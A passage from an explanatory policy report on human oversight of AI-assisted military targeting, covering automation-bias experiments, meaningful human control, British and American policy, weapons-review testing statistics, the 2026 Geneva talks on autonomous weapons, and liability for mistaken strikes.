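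Unexpectedly, people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after its advice. They had a 25 percent chance of doing so, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Skill also mattered, as participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every round wrong.

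Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, however, since the advice was often correct. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser who might be better. The results therefore show how much people relied on advice more clearly than whether they relied on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had been to university. To isolate real errors, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent.

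Those percentages understate the problem because they include rounds with correct advice, where nobody could make this mistake. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they thought it had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when they thought it was still in testing. The civilians' rates barely differed between the two conditions, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

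Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. This is plausible, but the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. The cadets were at an American academy and took the test three years after the civilians, who came from nine countries. Fewer than half of those invited took part. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in this analysis, so there is little sign that AI training in particular was responsible. Cadets are also not yet officers, and no one's life depended on their answers.

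The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. This would make distrust of good advice much more common than trust in bad advice, but the figures are probably too high. The number of rounds analysed roughly matches what a count of every easy round with AI advice would give, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Under that count, participants who were already right and had no reason to switch would be recorded as rejecting the advice.

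A rough correction is to assume that half the advice was correct and that participants' first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. On these assumptions, cadets rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and civilians about four-fifths. Both groups still ignored a lot of good advice, but the difference suggests that cadets may have been better at using good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

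*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. In all three, people did not defer more to an algorithm's prediction than to the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful. If the pattern occurs among border officers, they would be least likely to catch the mistakes that fit their prejudices.

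Better software can also make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The improvement can still be worthwhile. If better software reduced the wrong proposals in the earlier example from 100 to ten, and the catch rate fell from 60 to 20 percent, the number of mistakes that got through would fall from 40 to eight. But reviewers who catch only 20 percent of mistakes are a weak safeguard, and few would notice if an enemy found a way to deceive the software.

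None of the aircraft experiments measured what happens when a system fails to flag something and nobody looks for it. War on the Rocks describes a related "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A commander may examine each proposed target carefully without learning that the software left out a better one, or a way to avoid attacking.

### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

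Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude a person who just presses a button whenever a light comes on, but it does not specify what else the person must do.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people in charge and to the relevant facts around it. The second is that its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

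Patriot failed the first condition when it shot down the Tornado. The crew fired to stop an incoming missile, but the system's criteria also covered a friendly aircraft returning to base. It probably failed the second too, since the crew relied on criteria that other people had written and may not have known how broad those criteria were. On this account, human approval of each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control of a weapon.

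Governments use different wording for the human role they require. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the policies of Australia's partners. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". British military rules from 2024 require "appropriate human oversight", while a related policy document refers to "meaningful human control" achieved "through context-appropriate human involvement". NATO refers to appropriate levels of judgment and care.

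Human judgement, control, oversight and involvement are different requirements. A commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no further part in what happens. Control suggests an ability to change the outcome, while oversight could mean only watching. Involvement is the weakest of the four because anyone who contributes to an attack is involved in it.

Defenders of the word "appropriate" usually argue that no single rule would suit every weapon. A ship's crew that had to approve every interceptor could lose the ship, whereas a planner choosing which house to bomb the next day has time to look at photographs. Critics reply that if the standard varies with context, somebody has to say what each context requires. In *Killing By Code*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK calls the British wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". A policy could satisfy both sides by setting three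 things for each use, none of which appears in the phrases above: a minimum review time, the evidence a reviewer must see and the authority to refuse.

### British targeting plans

Britain's plans for faster targeting will test its stated commitment to meaningful human control. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee called for such control at every stage of an AI weapon's life. The government replied that it was already committed to meaningful human control (Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*).

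It has since begun work on a Digital Targeting Web, which will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* reports that the government has pledged more than £1 billion and promised a first working version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. By 2030, the people running it want to find and attack targets "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries". According to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026), the Ministry of Defence has also given 26 companies four-year contracts under Asgard, a programme to speed up the British Army's targeting. The contracts cover the "decide" stage, between finding a target and attacking it, where the reviewers work.

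The ministry says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon and that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have context-appropriate human involvement. But Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) says the Defence Investment Plan published on 30 June foresees weapons that strike without a person authorising each attack. This is a post on an aviation company's blog, so it is weak evidence of government policy, though it fits with what the officials were reportedly considering.

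The government could make this change without altering its public position. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement (UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*). A commander who sets an area and a time limit is involved, even if nobody sees the individual targets.

Limits set in advance, however, cannot replace a policy adviser's review of individual targets. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the armed forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander who could lawfully be killed but is in contact with a faction secretly exploring a ceasefire. Targeting software is unlikely to have information about secret talks. A policy adviser who knows about them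 can prevent the strike only by reviewing the target beforehand.

Review afterwards may be no stronger in Britain than in the United States. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry could not tell whether faster targeting was causing more mistakes.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

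Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that allow governments to use algorithms if people oversee them. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt systems they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

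Officials cite human approval as a defence. The Dutch foreign ministry called the impact of its visa software "minimal" because an official makes the final decision, and the admiral in charge of the campaign against Iran stressed that people kept final authority over what to attack. Both statements may be true, but they do not show that anyone was able to notice a mistake.

Reviewing individual cases also cannot correct a bad rule. Mysyshyn told the hearing that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct that assumption. A reviewer who only checks whether each person has those traits will not correct it either, and may approve every case without breaking the rule.

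One reply to Green is that people do more than catch errors. An officer who must sign for an attack can be held accountable for it, and can refuse if the whole operation seems wrong. This is a good reason to keep a person in the process, but only if the officer has real power to refuse, because otherwise the signature mainly protects the officer's superiors.

The evidence is also more mixed than Green's argument suggests. The West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received, and the Dutch civil servants did not defer to algorithms more than to experts. But the cadets could check the advice by looking at the aircraft. A reviewer who sees only that a man scored 87 out of 100 has nothing to check the score against, so the cadets' results give little reassurance about that kind of review.

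Green's concern is that the promise of oversight can persuade an agency to adopt software that leads to more mistakes overall, even if reviewers catch some of them. Suppose an agency's staff make 50 mistakes a month without software, and the agency adopts software that makes 100 because it expects reviewers to check the output. If the reviewers catch 20 of those mistakes, 80 will still get through, which is 30 more than before.

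Courts can discourage token human review by looking at what reviewers actually do. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and a lender might hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee confirm each result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

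Green would keep people in the process, but he would require agencies to show beforehand that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports their proposed oversight, and then to get public approval. Armed forces could hardly publish everything about a targeting system, but they could show a parliamentary committee how many mistakes their reviewers catch in tests.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

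Under the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Agencies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch, so an agency could comply with its wording and still give each officer 1,000 cases a day.

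Under the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the main users of such software, where they consider it disproportionate. The rule takes effect together with the Act's other duties for these systems.

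The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two reviewers working separately. If each catches 60 percent of mistakes and their errors are unrelated, 16 mistakes in 100 get past both, compared with 40 if the second simply follows the first. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews on a simulated flight task were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions. Those crews worked together, so the result does not show that separate checks would fail, but it is a warning against letting the second reviewer see the first one's answer.

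A second check also takes time. If the ten reviewers had to check all 1,000 cases twice, they would have 2.4 minutes for each check instead of 4.8. Two hurried reviewers might catch fewer mistakes than one who has twice as long.

### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Giving people independent evidence to check a system's output is one of the best-supported measures. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it for themselves. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations from the system may instead increase misplaced trust. Independent evidence has to come from a source that would not share the machine's mistake. The database entry for the school in Minab listed it as a military site, so rereading the entry would not have exposed the mistake, but a recent photograph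 would have shown a football pitch.

Researchers have also tested delaying the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make choices about food with the help of a simulated AI. One version made them answer before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. Compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so military officers allowed to choose their own software would probably avoid them.

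The aircraft experiments also had participants answer before they saw any advice. Targeting software normally shows its recommendation first, so automation bias may be worse in practice than those experiments suggest. A 30-second pause in each of 1,000 cases would take 500 minutes, about a tenth of the ten reviewers' time. The reviewers could spare that time, but a 30-second pause could be fatal for a ship under missile attack.

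Training helps less. In the study of crews, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems that the automation had failed to report. At the hearing, Chapa called for more AI education across the armed forces and special training for people who work on targeting. This might help an analyst question a proposed target, but would probably do less to help her notice a school that the software had not marked as one.

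Airport security software routinely inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners notice. An army could similarly include 50 proposals it knows to be wrong in every 1,000. At 4.8 minutes each, they would take 5 percent of the reviewers' time. If reviewers caught ten of the 50, their catch rate would be around 20 percent, give or take 11 points.

Planted mistakes may also keep reviewers alert, because people often miss what they rarely see. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching pictures missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. A pilot could attack a planted target that somebody had approved, so the software would have to withdraw these cases automatically before any order went out. Exercises would be a safer place to start, and RUSI recommends trying out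 the Digital Targeting Web in exercises at a realistic scale. Mysyshyn also wants tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system.

War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "red team" that continuously challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This is the only remedy here that could keep pace with faster targeting, but it remains a proposal. The red-team model could rely on the same outdated data as the model it checks, so an army would have to test it on known mistakes and count how many it found.

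No trial of volume limits in targeting seems to have been published, although the arithmetic in their favour is simple. The limits are hard to keep to, because a commander under pressure will want exceptions. And if ten reviewers can examine only 240 of 1,000 cases and software chooses which ones, its ranking decides much of the outcome before a person sees any of them. But a limit is easy to audit. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each case can approve at most three an hour, so an inspector who finds 40 approvals in an hour under one name knows that the review did not take place as planned, even without access to the secret intelligence behind the targets.

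## Legal review, testing and the rules states have agreed

An inspector can count a reviewer's approvals only once a system is in use, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires an earlier check. When states that have joined the protocol study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For most armed forces, this weapons review is the main legal check on a specification before the resulting system is used in combat.

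### What a weapons review examines

Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that circles over an area, looks for tanks and dives on any it finds. The reviewer, usually a military lawyer advised by engineers, first checks whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The reviewer then applies the general rules, which forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The review of a rifle can more or less stop there, because the soldier who fires it will apply the rules of distinction and precaution. The drone's software picks the target, so the reviewer must also assess whether a commander who used the drone as intended could comply with those rules. That requires evidence of how often the drone mistakes other vehicles for tanks.

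The reviewer can approve the drone, reject it, or approve it with restrictions, such as use only in open desert. A restriction protects people only if it also appears in the manual and the commander's orders. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of expert talks in Geneva, Singapore's delegate noted that lawyers assess a weapon's effects by its normal, intended or expected use. The review therefore does not have to cover every conceivable misuse.

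Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no outside body checks the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts reviews as a matter of policy. Türkiye, which has not joined either and exports many armed drones, told the Geneva talks that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. According to another United Nations transcript, it also said that the agreed text should not require anyone to share source code or training data. A state that buys a foreign drone may therefore have to rely on its own tests, without knowing which tanks appeared in the training data.

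### What a clean test result shows

If a system's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time, so they solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n when that bound is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. After ten, they can be 95 percent confident only that it is below about 26 percent. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound to about 1 in 630, and testers would need around 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

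Reviewers also need to know how many times the manufacturer ran the test. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the manufacturer runs the whole test ten times and reports only the best result, the chance that it can report no failures rises to 40 percent.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose 3,000 test images come from 30 villages, with 100 images of each. A model that recognises a village's school in one image will probably recognise it in the next, so the evidence about other villages is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. If the model makes no errors, the upper bound on its failure rate in other villages is therefore about 10 percent. Similarly, if only 60 of the trials involve surrendering soldiers, a test with no failures supports a failure rate below about 5 percent for them,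 whatever the total number of trials.

The bound applies only to the tested conditions. If all trials took place in daylight but a tenth of real attacks happen in smoke, where the system fails 20 percent of the time, the overall failure rate is at least 2 percent, which is 20 times the bound.

Some systems need much lower error rates. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, American advisers calculated that even a one-in-a-million error rate could have caused several shootdowns. Showing that a system does better than this would take about three million trials without an error, which is possible only in simulation. Those trials are informative if the simulator reproduces what goes wrong in war, such as a returning Tornado jet whose identification signal is not working.

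### When changed software needs another review

Article 36 refers to "new" weapons but doesn't specify how much a weapon must change to count as new. A rifle stays the same for decades, but developers may retrain a targeting model every month. Training the model to recognise a new type of tank can unintentionally change how it classifies tractors. Even unchanged software may need another review if the army moves it from the desert to a city.

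In a December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva experts asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or its anticipated effects. They did not reach agreement on this. At a meeting the week after the talks ended, France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the matters still to settle, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

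An army could make "significant" measurable by running the old and new versions on the same 3,000 recorded scenes. If they gave the same answer every time, testers could be 95 percent confident that the versions would differ on fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar scenes. If they disagreed on a scene, a person would look at it and decide which was right. This is cheaper than a full test, but it would miss any mistake that both versions make, and scenes recorded in the desert would not show how either version behaves in a city. The method also would not work for a weapon that keeps learning during a mission, because it has no fixed version to test.

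### Whether decision-support software needs a review

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 applies to software such as Lavender or Maven, which does not itself release weapons. On the narrow view, a weapon is something that causes harm, and software that informs an officer is more like a map. Armies use thousands of such tools, and their lawyers could not review them all.

The broader view of which software needs legal review relies on the phrase "means or method of warfare", which covers how a force fights as well as the weapons it uses. If software marks people for attack and officers spend 20 seconds on each, the software largely determines who dies, and the same model would clearly need a review if it were connected directly to a drone. This argument is stronger for software that nominates targets or estimates civilian deaths than for software that schedules fuel deliveries. An army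 could choose to review the first kind and not the second, even while lawyers disagree about what the law requires.

Few rules cover military software that leaves the decision to attack to an officer. The December draft excludes it by defining a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and the main American rules on autonomous weapons do not apply to systems that are not weapons.

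### The American directive

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must complete its attacks within the area and time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts.

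Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some are exempt, including weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, missions or operating environment differ substantially from those the officials approved, so retraining its model or moving it to a city can require another review. The directive sets no maximum error rate, and the officials decide which differences are substantial.

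Because the directive is Pentagon policy, a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill introduced by U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, would instead put design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons into law.

The directive's tests take place mostly before a weapon reaches the battlefield. If they support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, then 5,000 attacks should produce at most about five failures, allowing for chance. Thirty failures would show that the tests had missed something, but only if someone counted them. In 2022 the Pentagon set up a programme to do this kind of work, with staff to investigate civilian harm and a shared data platform so that commands could learn from one another's cases. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that its staff and funding had been cut.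 These cuts affect the testing of weapons as well as the treatment of victims, because they remove the main way to find out whether test results hold in war.

### The text that experts adopted in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. On 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, their experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement.

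The main changes since December appear in the delegates' statements and in Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", with control exercised directly or indirectly |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Law applicable in armed conflict |
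| Ethics | Chain of command must give due regard to ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | Must take the prohibitions and other requirements into account | Removed |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain if a weapon cannot comply with humanitarian law | Removed |
| System changes its own mission parameters | No significant changes without human intervention | Left for later talks |
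| Review of modified weapons | Required for changes with a significant impact | Left for later talks |

Human Rights Watch reads the change in the second row as limiting the wording to humanitarian law, which would exclude human rights law. It also reports that the final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which experts had added after December. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

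The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed the paragraph on manufacture because of a problem with its wording. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties they already had. He left the matter for possible future negotiations.

### What "control and human judgment" changes

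Israel supported the new word order because it thought "human judgment and control", read as a single idea, suggested that somebody must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. In the new order, "human" describes only the judgement. Israel said people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain also supported the change, saying that human mechanisms are only part of the controls an armed force uses. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text clarified that people exercise the control. Bangladesh warned that "indirectly" must not allow human involvement to become merely remote or procedural.

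Under the final wording, a commander who confines a drone to a ten-kilometre square for six hours and then stops supervising it could claim to have exercised indirect control. The old phrase might have allowed this too, since "context-appropriate" does not specify how much control is required. The measures attached to the phrase would have made more difference. The December draft asked states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and to make sure that they could deactivate the weapon in time. According to the chair, the final text still specifies how people exercise control and judgement, but Panama regretted that it left out practical guidance.

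Even the fullest draft gave engineers no maximum size for the area in which a weapon could operate. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC told delegates that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time, and it therefore opposed weakening them further or making them optional. Canada did not regard the measures as obligations that must all be met together. The ICRC's own standard is less strict than constant supervision. In its view, the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but people must control its effects in the circumstances of each attack. Singapore rejected a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, because an air defence crew might have only seconds to respond.

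Hours before the adoption, the chair recorded that the definition covers any system capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without an operator, whatever its designers intended. It would therefore include a ship's air defence with an automatic mode, even if the crew normally approved each shot. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets, such as a formation that officers have picked out, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. The definition covers a drone that looks for any tank, but apparently not one that can attack only the vehicles in a chosen formation, although that drone could still mistake a nearby ambulance for one of them.

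None of this is binding. Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that "must" in the text reflects only duties a state already has.

### Two more years of talks

The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the elements. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, but a majority of the parties is not enough to start them.

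Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument. According to Anews, experts now have two years to develop it and recommend what legal force it should have, and a binding protocol is one option.

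The two main opponents of binding rules give different reasons. Russia said in September that existing law applies fully and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. It accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide its form. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. The United States focused on unfinished work, asking for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about how they apply the law.

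Austria answered that only a process aimed at a concrete result could resolve the remaining questions, and that another round of discussion would not. Panama proposed that the experts meet for no more than five days a year if they were only going to keep talking. The American argument has some force, since the experts ran out of time on real technical problems such as modified software. But more time will not help with provisions that governments oppose for other reasons, and some of the text dropped in September had been discussed for years.

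The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The elements do not include either ban in those terms. Before the final session, the ICRC had asked the experts to restore a rule limiting targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The December draft had contained a similar limit.

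Treaty supporters could try the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The ICRC says 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in one of the Assembly's committees in October. Groups of states negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the convention after talks within it had disappointed them. Most members of those treaties comply, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. South Africa wants to negotiate binding rules but opposes moving the talks elsewhere, because it thinks rules need the states with diverse security interests that the convention brings together. Negotiating elsewhere could produce a stronger treaty, but the main producers may ignore it, while they might follow a text they had weakened within the convention.

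### Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

Investigators can enforce any rule only if they can establish what happened. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a 2026 conference on military AI, with more than 80 delegations, recommended that armed forces document their decisions when using automated weapons to establish accountability. The December draft from Geneva required states to have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations.

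Investigators would need more than a record of the final approval. They would need the system's inputs, its display and the operator's actions, as well as the software version, its threshold, the age of the data and how much time the operator had to look at the output. They would also need the limits the commander set, any legal advice and the casualty estimate. Developers have to keep a copy of each version, because without it nobody can rerun an old decision after the system is retrained.

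These records can distinguish between explanations that look the same from outside. Suppose a drone destroys a school bus. If the log shows a score of 0.97 for "military truck", the model misidentified the bus. If the score was 0.60 and the threshold had been 0.90 until that morning, somebody lowered the threshold. If the commander had ordered an attack on every vehicle in the square, the software carried out that order. Another body should hold a copy of the log, because the unit that carried out the attack has a reason to get rid of it if it is embarrassing.

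### Who may be liable

A state is in principle responsible for what its armed forces do, and a faulty model does not excuse it. If an attack broke the law of war, the state owes reparation whether or not anyone can identify a guilty person. Reparation is hard to collect, because foreign courts generally cannot try a state for acts of war and international courts need its consent. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two states settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting liability.

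Commanders and operators are usually guilty of a war crime only if they acted with intent and knowledge. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an officer is guilty of launching a disproportionate attack only if they knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, and the UN mission on the Minab strike based its finding of a war crime on recklessness. Test results can decide a case based on recklessness. A commander who has read that a drone fails 20 percent of the time in smoke, and launches it into smoke beside a village, has knowingly taken that risk. A commander who was told only that the drone was "99 percent accurate" probably has not, though whoever withheld the details may be responsible.

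Commanders are also responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. This rule fits software poorly because a model cannot commit a crime. Under the December draft, people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, but that does not make an honest mistake a crime. Good records do not guarantee punishment either. The Pentagon's investigator found no violation of the law in the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021, which killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

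Suppliers have the most protection, at least in American courts. Relatives of people killed on the airliner sued both the government and the companies that built the *Vincennes*'s air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Outside combat, a contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The Supreme Court set these conditions in 1988 in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a case about a helicopter's escape hatch. They give a supplier of targeting software a reason to disclose its failed tests and to ask for an exact specification. A contract that requires only a model that "complies with the law of war" would give the supplier a weak defence,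 because it leaves the supplier to decide what that means.
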